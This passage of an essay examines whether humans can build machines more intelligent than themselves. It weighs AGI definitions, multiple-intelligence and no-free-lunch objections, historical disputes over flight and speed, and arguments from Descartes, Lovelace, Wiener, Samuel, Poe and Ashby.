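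Bostrom's criterion is also stricter than the positive claim requires. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) uses a similar standard, under which a set of AI systems must together reach human level on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some. It points out that no single human brain has human-level intelligence in this sense, because nobody matches the best person at everything. A machine could therefore fall well short of this standard and still outdo the people who built it.

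Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They take ten domains from it, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories. The researchers concede that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia.

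Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. From the same ten scores for GPT-5, the ordinary average is 58, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the scores' product) is 16, and his own measure, which averages over a range of such methods, is 24. Because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero score with a tiny positive number, and a smaller one would have given a result below 16.

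*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this kind of definition with specifying whom the machine has to match, but finds it unclear whether a machine may qualify by doing well only when someone prompts it. The scale is also limited as a test of the positive claim because it stops at 100%, so it can show that a machine has matched a well-educated adult but not that it has surpassed one.

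### Kelly's case against a single scale

Kelly thinks it is a mistake to look for a single number that measures intelligence. He compares the ladder of intelligence, with ants near the bottom and geniuses near the top, to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans on the highest rung. The biologist David Hillis instead drew the species as a circle, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim, all equally evolved. Kelly believes minds also differ in kind. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

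These examples are good evidence that intelligence has more than one dimension, but they do not show that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), answers Kelly with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, hit accurately and hit with power. The author is sure that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better than he is, because each is better at every one of these. This is dominance, which can be judged without a single scale. A reader replied in the comments that people know which skills make up centre field but may not know which make up intelligence. That is a fair point about the list of skills, but it makes the comparison hard to complete rather than meaningless.

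Kelly also makes a prediction that depends on such a comparison. He expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but thinks that "no one entity will do all we do better". A single machine that did everything better would prove him wrong, so he must understand what it would mean for a machine to be better at everything. He doubts that anyone will build one because he thinks engineers always have to trade one quality against another. His prediction is close to the negative claim, and it could be true or false.

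A second reply to Kelly is that human abilities vary together more than his picture suggests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single statistical factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, and that very different sets of tests give almost the same *g*. So when we compare people, the choice of weights often makes little difference to who ranks higher. Psychologists still disagree about why abilities vary together. There may be one underlying ability, the tests may draw on overlapping processes, or different abilities may strengthen one another as a child develops.

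A pattern found among people need not hold between people and machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is superb at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Krakauer looked for a similar factor among AI models and found that it accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of this is to be expected, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything and developers train them on overlapping collections of text. When he divided the models by period and used four benchmarks, the figure fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The 64% figure comes from only four models. If the decline is real, it is becoming more common for one model to be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, and the weight given to each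 task matters more.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Kelly's point about trade-offs seems to have mathematical support in the "no free lunch" theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Chollet's summary of the theorems as proving that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems.

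A card game shows why. Someone lays out three cards, each red or black, and shows the player the first two. The player then guesses the colour of the third. There are eight possible rows, and each combination of the first two cards is followed by red in one row and black in another. A player who always guesses that the third card will match the second is right in four of the eight rows, as is a player who always guesses that it won't. A player who guesses by tossing a coin is also right in four on average.

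The result depends on counting all eight rows equally. If the dealer tends to put cards of the same colour together, the first player does better than the other two. The world resembles such a dealer, since most of the problems people care about contain patterns, and an agent that finds them does better than one that does not. Legg and Hutter therefore say that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which gives different weights to different environments. Counting every possible problem equally would also mean that a chess champion is no better at solving problems than a coin toss, and that nobody could be more intelligent than anybody else.

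Yampolskiy suggests that a machine could escape the theorems by choosing among many algorithms it contains, but a procedure for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems still apply. His better argument is that human intelligence is specialised too. He cites an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a surgeon scrambled the fibres of an infant's optic nerve, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, although the eye would be sending the same information. People are good at the problems their brains suit, and another design might suit the same problems better.

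Trade-offs do not have to keep machines at the human level either. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, argues that many limits on the human brain come from its need for energy and cooling and from the width of the birth canal. None of these restricts a computer in the same way. The essay adds that people's mental abilities correlate positively, which they would not do if improving one usually damaged another. A general-purpose machine might beat people in every field even if a specialised machine beat it in each one.

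Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all the environments that a computer could simulate. Their proof finds a point at which two agents would act differently and constructs an environment that from then on rewards only one of them. In the three-task example, the extra task might be "do what the builder would do at this moment". Adding such a task can always turn dominance back into a mixed case, so dominance is possible only over a limited list of tasks. But a task that rewards someone merely for being the builder doesn't test intelligence, and a sceptic who adds one has to explain why it belongs on the list.

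### When people change the criterion

People have changed the list many times. Legg and Hutter mention memory and arithmetic, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence and now regard as trivial for a machine. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed in the 1970s that whenever someone got a computer to do something that had seemed to require thought, critics replied that it was not really thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. Tesler's remark often describes critics accurately, but using it as a definition would make the negative claim true whatever engineers built, because every success would remove a task from the list.

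According to secretGeek's *Real AI*, the mathematician Richard Hamming held that people will never build a "genuine" AI because their egos will not let them accept any machine as generally intelligent. Whenever a machine succeeds by the current measure, they will debunk that measure and invent another that the machine fails. Pride probably explains some of this behaviour. But a proud person may still have noticed a real fault in a measure, and attributing every objection to pride makes the explanation impossible to refute.

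Believers can also change the criterion to favor their view. Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that existing AI was arguably already smarter than any human, if one averages performance over all possible problems. But if all those problems count equally, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that every agent has the same average performance.

Chess shows how changing a test of intelligence can be legitimate. People used to treat chess as a sign of general intelligence because humans who played it well could usually learn other difficult things. Deep Blue showed that this auxiliary assumption fails for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Those who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned something. They would have been protecting a belief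 only if they had also denied that Deep Blue was better at chess.

Whether a change to a test is fair depends on the test's purpose. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of scientific questions, from its Intelligence Index because the leading models had saturated it, meaning that they all did equally well and it no longer separated them. It also gave more weight to questions that it keeps private, so that developers cannot train their models on them. Both changes make sense for ranking models against each other, but dropping a saturated test could be a serious mistake when comparing machines with people. If machines get nearly every question right and people do not, the test covers a task on which machines are ahead, and the comparison should include it.

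A test can also change while the criterion behind it stays the same. When Chollet proposed an intelligence test in 2019, he said that skill acquired through heavy training was not what he meant by intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation launched a successor to that test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. In *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, Harvey (2026) compares its demands to working out an unfamiliar app without a tutorial. Replacing familiar puzzles with unfamiliar ones therefore applies Chollet's definition without changing it.

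A sceptic can follow the same practice to revise the list without protecting the negative claim. He can say what was wrong with the old task, other than that a machine did it, and name the new tasks before anyone has tried a machine on them. He should also give the new tasks to the builders. If neither the machine nor its builders can write a great symphony, the machine's failure does not show that the builders are more intelligent.

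## How claims about strength, speed and flight were settled

The third premise of the unfalsifiability argument is that strength, speed and flight had agreed criteria, so the machines that outdid people in those respects are no guide to intelligence. The history only partly supports this. Witnesses could usually agree on what a machine had done, but what it *could* do was harder to agree on. One dispute over whether a machine could fly lasted from 1914 to 1942.

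### The medieval engineer and the stoker

W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, imagined how the engineers of the Middle Ages must have reasoned about strength. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His engineers know the lever, the cog and the pulley, which all increase force by reducing the distance moved. A man who uses a lever to raise a stone five times as heavy as he could lift alone has to push his end five times as far as the stone rises, so he gets out no more work than he puts in. The engineers conclude that no machine could amplify a man's power.

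Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep every wheel in a factory turning. Energy is conserved in both stages of the process. First, his muscles supply the energy to lift the coal. Then the burning coal supplies the energy to make steam, which turns the wheels. Lifting a kilogram of coal by one metre takes about 10 joules, while burning it releases roughly 25 million. Even if the engine wastes nine tenths of that, the wheels receive about 250,000 times the energy the stoker put in.

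The engineers were right about machines that run on muscle alone, but they had made an auxiliary assumption without noticing it, that muscle was the only source of energy available. Ashby told the story to suggest that a designer might amplify intelligence in two stages too. He calculated that a brain-worker with an amplifier as powerful as a workman's thousand horsepower could bring an IQ of a million to his problems, but this wrongly treats IQ as an amount, like horsepower.

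The engineers could correctly have ruled out a perpetual motion machine, which would do work for ever with no supply of energy. In *Constructor Theory*, the physicist David Deutsch (2012) compares two explanations of why such a machine fails. One is "that axle exerts too small a torque on the wheel"; the other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who knows only the first may spend his life improving axles, whereas the second rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of.

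The law has also survived observations that might have overturned it. Around 1900 physicists found that radium gives off heat year after year with no visible source of energy. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote, evidently of radium, that it embodied "perpetual motion itself, almost". Physicists later traced the heat to energy that radium atoms release as they break up. Half of any sample is gone in about 1,600 years, so the source of heat gradually runs down.

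### Trains and the speed of light

Anyone with a watch and a measured mile can check a claim about speed. In 1825 the *Quarterly Review*, a London magazine, ridiculed the idea that locomotives would travel twice as fast as stagecoaches, which managed about ten miles an hour. The reviewer compared riding on such a train to being fired off on a rocket, but cited no law of nature. Four years later the locomotive Rocket reached about 30 miles an hour in trials near Liverpool. Popular histories also repeat a warning, usually credited to the science writer Dionysius Lardner, that rail passengers would suffocate, but they rarely give a source and it may be a later invention.

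The claim that no vehicle can reach the speed of light has much better support. According to Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, the energy needed to bring a body of mass m from rest to a speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At 90% of the speed of light this comes to about 1.3mc², at 99% to 6.1mc² and at 99.9% to 21mc². The energy grows without limit as v approaches c, so no finite supply of fuel is enough, whatever engine the designers choose. Physicists see the effect in particle accelerators, where fast particles keep gaining energy but gain hardly any more speed.

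Even measurements of speed depend on other assumptions, such as that the equipment is working properly. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, had arrived from Geneva about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The next year they found a badly connected cable in their timing equipment. Most physicists had suspected a fault from the start, because the rule that nothing travels faster than light had passed so many other tests.

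### Newcomb's case against flight

Newcomb was one of the best-known scientists in America when he took up flying machines in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, relied on a law that is still correct. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but the area of its wings only fourfold. Suppose a small machine weighs W and its wings can support a total weight L. A copy *s* times as long weighs s³W and can support s²L at the same speed, so it stays up only if

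s³W ≤ s²L, that is, s ≤ L/W

A model whose wings could support ten times its own weight might be made ten times as long before it could lift only itself. Newcomb inferred that the smallest machines would fly first. He expected the first successful one to be made by a watchmaker and to carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and he thought a machine that carried a man would require some new metal or some new force.

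Newcomb returned to the subject in The Independent in October 1903. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper digest of that article, repeats his example of a tiny machine that can fly around a room carrying a button. He argued that a machine twice as large in every dimension might carry two or three buttons, but never more than four. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage in which he asks of a pilot trying to land, "How is he ever going to stop?" Newcomb reasoned that only speed keeps the machine in the air, so the pilot begins to fall once he slows down.

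The main argument is weakened by the fact that the law does not specify a maximum size. That size depends on L/W, which varies with the engine, the materials, the shape of the wings and above all the speed. Newcomb knew this, and wrote in *Side-lights on Astronomy* that a plane ten feet square could carry a man if it moved at a few hundred feet per second. He also reported Alexander Graham Bell's objection that a designer could avoid the law's limit by changing the model as it grew, in effect joining many small machines together. Newcomb agreed that his law applied only to copies of a single model. He then asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand little machines, which is a difficult engineering problem but not an impossible one.

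Despite these concessions, Newcomb wrote that men could not fly long distances with any combination of known materials, machinery and forces, and that this was as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He thought people who still hoped for a flying machine relied more on "general faith in what mankind is going to do" than on reasoning or experience. Bringsjord and his colleagues made much the same charge against believers in the Singularity a century later. According to Newcomb's preface, the chapter on flight came mainly from The Independent and partly from McClure's. By the time he republished it in the 1906 book, the Wright brothers had been flying for more than two years.

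The New York Times had a weaker argument. On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, launched his piloted flying machine, the Aerodrome, from a houseboat, and it fell into the Potomac River. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) quotes the newspaper's editorial from two days later. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings would take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. He then supposed that mathematicians and mechanics would need "from one million to ten million years" to build a flying machine. This makes engineers a thousand times slower than natural selection, and he did not explain why. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial. EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019) gets the number in its title by subtracting those 69 days from one million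 years.

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. The fourth flight that day covered 852 feet and lasted 59 seconds. The Wright brothers used wood, cloth and a petrol engine, without any of the discoveries that Newcomb had thought necessary. They said that a machine carrying a man had raised itself by its own power, flown level without losing speed and landed without being wrecked. Their description amounts to a criterion of flight. The condition about power excludes gliders, and the condition about speed excludes a leap from a ramp.

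Newcomb's forecast about the insect had now proved false, but a flight of 852 feet was too short to refute his claim about long distances. In October 1905 Wilbur Wright flew about 24 miles, and that claim was no longer worth defending.

### Whether Langley's machine could have flown

Langley had tried again on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew, but the rear wings collapsed at the launch. He blamed the launching gear and wrote that the machine had never had a chance to fly. This was reasonable, because each attempt had tested the Aerodrome and its catapult together, so the failures did not show whether the machine could have flown after a good launch.

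In 1914 Langley's successor at the Smithsonian, Charles Walcott, hired the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss to test whether Langley's 1903 Aerodrome could fly. Curtiss was a poor choice because a court had just ruled that he had infringed the Wrights' patent, and he stood to gain if an earlier machine turned out to be capable of flight. The Smithsonian's official observer, Albert Zahm, was also Curtiss's expert witness in the patent case. Charles Abbot records in *The 1914 Tests of the Langley "Aerodrome"* (1942) that the machine, with Langley's engine, rose several times from a lake at Hammondsport, New York, and stayed up for about five seconds at most. The Smithsonian then announced repeatedly that the tests had shown that the 1903 machine was capable of sustained flight with a man "without essential modification". Its museum later displayed the Aerodrome with a label calling it the first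 man-carrying aeroplane "capable of sustained free flight".

Orville Wright was so offended that in 1928 he sent the brothers' machine, the Flyer, to England. By then both sides agreed that the Wrights had flown first, but they were still arguing over the word "capable". Abbot, now the secretary, tried to end what he called an "unfortunate controversy" with a pamphlet, *The Relations Between the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright Brothers* (1928), which includes a resolution by the Smithsonian's governing board crediting the Wrights with the first successful flight.

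The dispute was partly about criteria. Five seconds in the air is hardly "sustained" flight, and the parties also had to decide how much Curtiss could change before the aircraft was no longer Langley's. Orville compared the two versions on 35 points. Curtiss's team had flattened the curve of the wings, replaced most of the ribs, moved the posts that braced the wings, reshaped the propellers to resemble early Wright ones, and added controls that Langley's pilot never had. The machine weighed 1,170 pounds with its pilot, up from 850 in 1903.

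In 1942 Abbot accepted Orville's list as correct and said that the tests "did not warrant" the Smithsonian's claims. This withdrew a piece of evidence that the Aerodrome could have flown, but Abbot did not say that it could not have, and he left experts to draw their own conclusions.

Other evidence makes it very probable that Langley's machine could not have flown. When the Hammondsport team put back a single post like the one that had originally braced the rear wings, the wings folded up on the next take-off, as they had in 1903. In 2004 engineers at the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and found that the loads at launch were greater than the structure could bear. As Deutsch notes, people understand an engineer's conclusion that a structure would collapse if someone built it, even if nobody ever does. The claim that Langley's machine could have flown can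 be tested indirectly in the same way, by testing its parts.

After Orville died in 1948, his estate sold the Flyer to the Smithsonian for a dollar under a contract that *The Smithsonian Contract* dates to 23 November of that year. The German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA) quotes a clause that bars the Smithsonian from displaying any statement that an earlier aircraft "was capable of carrying a man under its own power in controlled flight". If the museum breaks this rule, it has to give the Flyer back. Fox News' *Smithsonian releases Wright Brothers contract detailing first in flight claims* reports an aviation historian's complaint that the clause forces the museum to ignore the truth. Whether or not he is right about who flew first, the contract only restricts what the museum may display and is not evidence of what any machine could do.

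### What the cases have in common

| Claim of impossibility | Measure | Who could check | What backed the claim | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can amplify a man's power | Work put in and work got out | Anyone who could weigh a load and measure a lift | Experience with levers and pulleys | Steam engines |
| No machine can run for ever without energy | Energy put in and work got out | Anyone able to look for a hidden supply | Conservation of energy | The law, which still stands |
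| Trains cannot go twice as fast as coaches | Miles per hour | Anyone with a watch | Ridicule and fear of accidents | Faster trains, by 1829 |
| Nothing can carry passengers at the speed of light | Speed | Physicists with precise clocks | Relativity | The law, which still stands |
| No machine can carry a man in flight | Time and distance in the air, under the machine's own power | Anyone watching | The law of weight and wing area, with a guess about engines and materials | The Wrights' flights |
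| Langley's machine could not have flown in 1903 | The same, for a flight that nobody made | Engineers with models and wind tunnels | The weakness of its wings | Tests of parts, which make it very likely but not certain |

The claims of impossibility that survived rest on a tested law, while those that failed relied on experience, ridicule or a law combined with a guess. How clear the criterion was does not explain the difference, because the measure of speed was equally clear for trains and for light.

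Criteria mattered more when someone claimed a success. The Wrights' conditions for flight were too strict for a hop to satisfy, and later flights met them so easily that their exact wording stopped mattering. People kept arguing only about the Aerodrome, a borderline case. This weakens the third premise, because a machine that met every sensible criterion could settle the question of flight without everyone first accepting a precise one.

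### Deutsch's principle

Deutsch has turned the lesson about laws into a general principle. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a set of reader's notes on his 2011 book, quotes his statement that any physical transformation is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it or "achievable, given the right knowledge". He argues for this in *Constructor Theory* by considering a task that no law forbids but nobody ever performs. If people merely lack the money or know-how, the task is still possible in his sense. If the obstacle would remain whatever anyone learned, then the statement that it must remain would itself be a law of nature, and the task would be forbidden after all.

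If Deutsch is right, anyone who says people cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves is claiming that some law of nature forbids it. They should be able to say what kind of law that might be. Deutsch remarks that disputes about aeroplanes and similar inventions have never been based on fundamental theory, only on the participants' intuitions. Newcomb is a partial exception because he did cite a law, but the rest of his argument relied on intuition.

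The Substack essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* considers the objection that the principle is a tautology: if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. The essay replies that the principle has real content because it denies any barrier other than the laws of nature. That is a fair reply, but it does not answer Kelly's doubt about whether people are intelligent enough to find the knowledge. The machine might be achievable given the right knowledge, but that knowledge might be beyond us. Newcomb raised this possibility in 1901, writing that a supernatural being who tried to explain the inside of a molecule to us might do no better than we would at explaining a ship's engines to a fish. Deutsch thinks that human understanding has no such boundary, but this further claim does not follow from the principle alone.

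Deutsch is a fallibilist, meaning he expects even the best current theories to contain errors. So even if no known law rules out such a machine, an undiscovered one might. Howard Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today, found Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping" and thought Deutsch's fallibilism undermined some of them, though Barnum's main example was quantum theory.

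### Carrying the comparison over to intelligence

AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to the risks of AI, makes the usual comparison. It says that people have built skyscrapers much larger than themselves, bulldozers much stronger and aeroplanes much faster, and that there are good reasons to think machines can similarly become much better than people at solving problems in general.

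Newcomb warned against a cruder version of this argument, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". Although he was wrong about flight, he was right that this inference fails. People who list past inventions tend to list the ones that worked. Their lists would be less encouraging if they included projects like the two that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra recalled in his 1984 lecture *The threats to computing science*: an elixir of eternal youth and a stone that would turn things into gold. Nobody has found the elixir. Deutsch describes how a particle accelerator could turn hydrogen into gold, but it would take too much energy to be profitable.

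Besides the list, AISafety.info says that a computer can be as large as a warehouse, that its signals can travel millions of times faster than those in a brain, and that people can copy a program as easily as a file. These reasons do not depend on earlier machines having surpassed people. The list is useful mainly against the idea that a machine can never outdo its makers in anything, which the steam engine refuted long ago. Once that idea is rejected, anyone who thinks intelligence is an exception has to explain what is special about it.

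The psychologist Steven Pinker compared "superintelligence" with "superpower" in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published the comparison in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Anyone can define a superpower as an ability such as flight, great strength or X-ray vision, and could recognise Superman on meeting him. But no single physiology produces all these abilities, and larger doses of steroids will not give an athlete X-ray vision. Engineers use different technologies to build machines that fly and machines that see X-rays. Pinker thinks that "intelligence" also lumps together unlike mechanisms, so it makes no sense to imagine increasing the amount of it.

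The objection that intelligence involves many mechanisms is a good one against anyone who expects it to increase as a single quantity. It is weaker against the claim that people can build machines more intelligent than themselves, which does not require a single mechanism. Flight also involves different mechanisms. A balloon floats, a bird flaps and an aeroplane pushes a fixed wing through the air, but these differences don't make "flying" a useless word or show that people cannot fly. Similarly, a machine could be more intelligent than its builders even if its intelligence came from fifty separate mechanisms.

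Pinker also says that a sceptic who met a real Superman would readily use the word "superpower". Aaronson noticed how much Pinker concedes here. If people could recognise superintelligence when they saw it, the idea is coherent, and the dispute is about whether anyone can build it. Pinker's position then looks like a confident claim that people cannot build it, and it does not support the premise that a success would be impossible to recognise.

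Aaronson's best reply is that the general-purpose computer combines many different abilities in one device. A sceptic in the nineteenth century might have asked why one device should let people talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations, as if a single superpower lay behind them all. Pinker stressed that AI's successes came from engineering directed at particular problems, but this has become less true since he wrote. A single language model now translates, writes programs and solves mathematical problems, although its developers did not build a separate mechanism for each.

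Intelligence differs from the older cases, but only in degree. A person can beat an aeroplane in a race across a room, and a bulldozer cannot climb a rope. We still call the aeroplane faster and the bulldozer stronger because we have a few purposes in mind, such as covering long distances and moving heavy loads. We want intelligence for hundreds of purposes, so cases where a machine does better on some and worse on others are more common and harder to dismiss.

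In the same lecture, Dijkstra said that the question of whether machines can think was about as relevant as "whether Submarines Can Swim". English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but seldom say that submarines swim, and this habit of speech does not affect how deep or how far a submarine can go. Dijkstra mocked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever we do better and more cheaply, but his remark applies to enthusiasts and sceptics alike. A naval engineer can compare a submarine with a swimmer for speed, depth and range without deciding whether the submarine swims.

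## Whether a machine can exceed what its makers put into it

The fourth premise of the unfalsifiability argument is that no accepted law of nature or mathematical theorem settles whether people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. To overturn this premise, someone who believes people can't build one needs a law that forbids such machines. People most often offer the principle that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it.

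### Descartes' rule about causes

René Descartes gave the idea its most general form in his *Meditations* of 1641. His rule, which Lee quotes in *Descartes' Causal Principles*, was that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. An efficient cause is whatever brings a thing about. Descartes used the rule to argue that only God could have caused the idea of God that he found in his own mind.

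In the passage of the Third Meditation that SparkNotes reproduces, Descartes says that the idea of a substance, such as a stone, contains more reality than the idea of a property, such as the stone's shape, and that the idea of God contains more than the idea of any finite thing. If "reality" meant intelligence, the rule would imply the negative claim, but on Descartes's scale people and machines are both finite things. A machine that outdid everyone at everything would rank no higher than its builders, so the rule does not forbid it.

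The rule concerns a machine's total cause, which includes the science its builders learned at school, the examples they trained it on and the people who produced both. If the rule applies to intelligence, it implies only that the machine cannot exceed all of these together, so the machine might still be more intelligent than each person who worked on it.

The rule that a cause must be at least as intelligent as its effect seems to be false, because natural selection has no mind and it produced people. A believer can reply that God guided evolution, so the total cause was more intelligent than its effect. But God would then also be part of the total cause of any machine that people build, so the rule would not limit what the machine could do.

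### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She was warning readers not to exaggerate the powers of this one machine, but many people have since treated her remark as a law about all computers.

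Lovelace also knew that people can order a calculation without knowing its result. She pointed out that the engine could work out a formula without anyone having done so first. One of her examples was the motion of the Moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 numbers that describe the irregularities in its path, and their results agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to eliminate calculation errors in such work, which people knew how to do but could not do reliably.

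In his 1950 reply to Lovelace's remark, Turing pointed out that people tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once. This mistake makes her remark look like a stricter limit on machines than it is. A child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine the best move in every position, but no grandmaster knows all those moves.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who gave cybernetics its name, rejected the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main evidence was IBM's work on checkers. A learning program used the record of past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours it could beat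 the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but he warned that they might do so long after it had finished its task.

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had learned to beat him, published a reply in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his claim that, except when a machine malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

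Samuel's view is consistent with what his program did. He put in rules for playing and learning, and its skill at checkers resulted from them. If "put in" covers every consequence of what a programmer writes, the saying is true of every program, including one that outperforms every person at everything. If it covers only what the programmer already knew or could already do, Samuel's program is a counterexample.

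Samuel was mainly arguing about will and responsibility, and he did not set a low limit on how skilled machines could become. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, but he also expected computers to take over many of the tasks that Wiener had once thought beyond them.

### Poe's proof about chess

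Edgar Allan Poe believed he could prove a limit on machines by reasoning alone. In Richmond, Virginia, he had watched the Turk, a figure that sat at a large wooden box, played chess against members of the public and usually won. Wolfgang von Kempelen had built it in 1769, and the showman Johann Maelzel was touring America with it. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe argued that a mind must be controlling the Turk and that this was "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

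He compared chess with calculation. In algebra, the data determine the second step, which determines the third, and so on to the end, so an engineer can arrange wheels to carry them out. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before. Even if the Turk's own moves were fixed in advance, its opponent's free choices would disrupt them.

Poe was right that no machine could play good chess by working through a fixed list of moves, but a machine can apply a fixed rule to the current position, so that each of its opponent's moves becomes new data. Ashford (2017), in *The Mechanical Turk*, notes that Babbage's work was already making Poe's idea of a calculating machine obsolete when Poe wrote. Poe was thinking of Babbage's first engine, which did a limited range of arithmetic. Babbage's later Analytical Engine could in principle have run a program that scores every available move and plays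 the highest-scoring one.

Poe also argued, later in the Southern Literary Messenger essay, that a true machine would always win. He thought that once an inventor had found the principle for winning one game, extending it to all games would be no harder. He concluded that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost. Poe overlooked the amount of work involved. A program may have a good way of comparing moves and still lose because it cannot look far enough ahead.

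The Turk did have a man inside, and some of Poe's observations were much better evidence of this than his proof. Just before the Turk moved a piece, something stirred beneath its left shoulder. If the opponent took back his move at that moment, the Turk's arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had changed nothing on the Turk's board. Whatever controlled the arm could evidently see the opponent's board.

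By 1841, according to Ashford, Poe no longer thought chess was beyond calculation. He now considered checkers a better test of the highest powers of the mind, and Samuel's program later beat its author at that game.

### Choosing what will do the choosing

Ashby considered the argument that a machine can do no more than its designer because it "can select only what he has made it to select". He thought this plausible enough to need a careful answer. He modelled that answer on his story of the stoker, who releases far more energy by lifting a little coal than he used to lift it.

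Ashby began by treating the solution of a problem as a selection from possible answers, which are easy to generate. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, which he could encode in 73 binary digits. He calculated that if each molecule's turn to the left or right after a collision counts as one digit, every cubic centimetre of air produces the code for this equation more than 100,000 times a second. It produces the code for cos²x + sin²x = 2 just as often. A child who doodles equations at random also produces both right and wrong ones, and learns mathematics by ceasing to write the wrong ones.

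Selection can be measured in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose Ashby needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. His one-bit choice has led to a much larger one. Similarly, the directors of a large firm can appoint a personnel manager and leave him to choose hundreds of staff.

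This refutes the assumption that a process can't select more than its designer did. It doesn't show that a machine can be more intelligent than its designer, because Ashby could have looked up the number himself, and the secretary relied on the people who compiled the directory. A machine that exceeds its designer has to find something the designer could not have found.

Ashby's own machine, the Homeostat, came closer to this. It had four interacting boxes of electrical components and four needles that were supposed to rest at the centre. Whenever the needles became unstable, the machine changed the settings inside the boxes until the needles settled. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers. He specified what would count as success, but he did not know which combinations would achieve it.

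In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about chess. A programmer who stored a good move for every position would never finish, and the program would play no better than he did. Deep Blue's programmers instead wrote a search for winning moves. They could no longer predict the machine's exact moves, only that they would be good.

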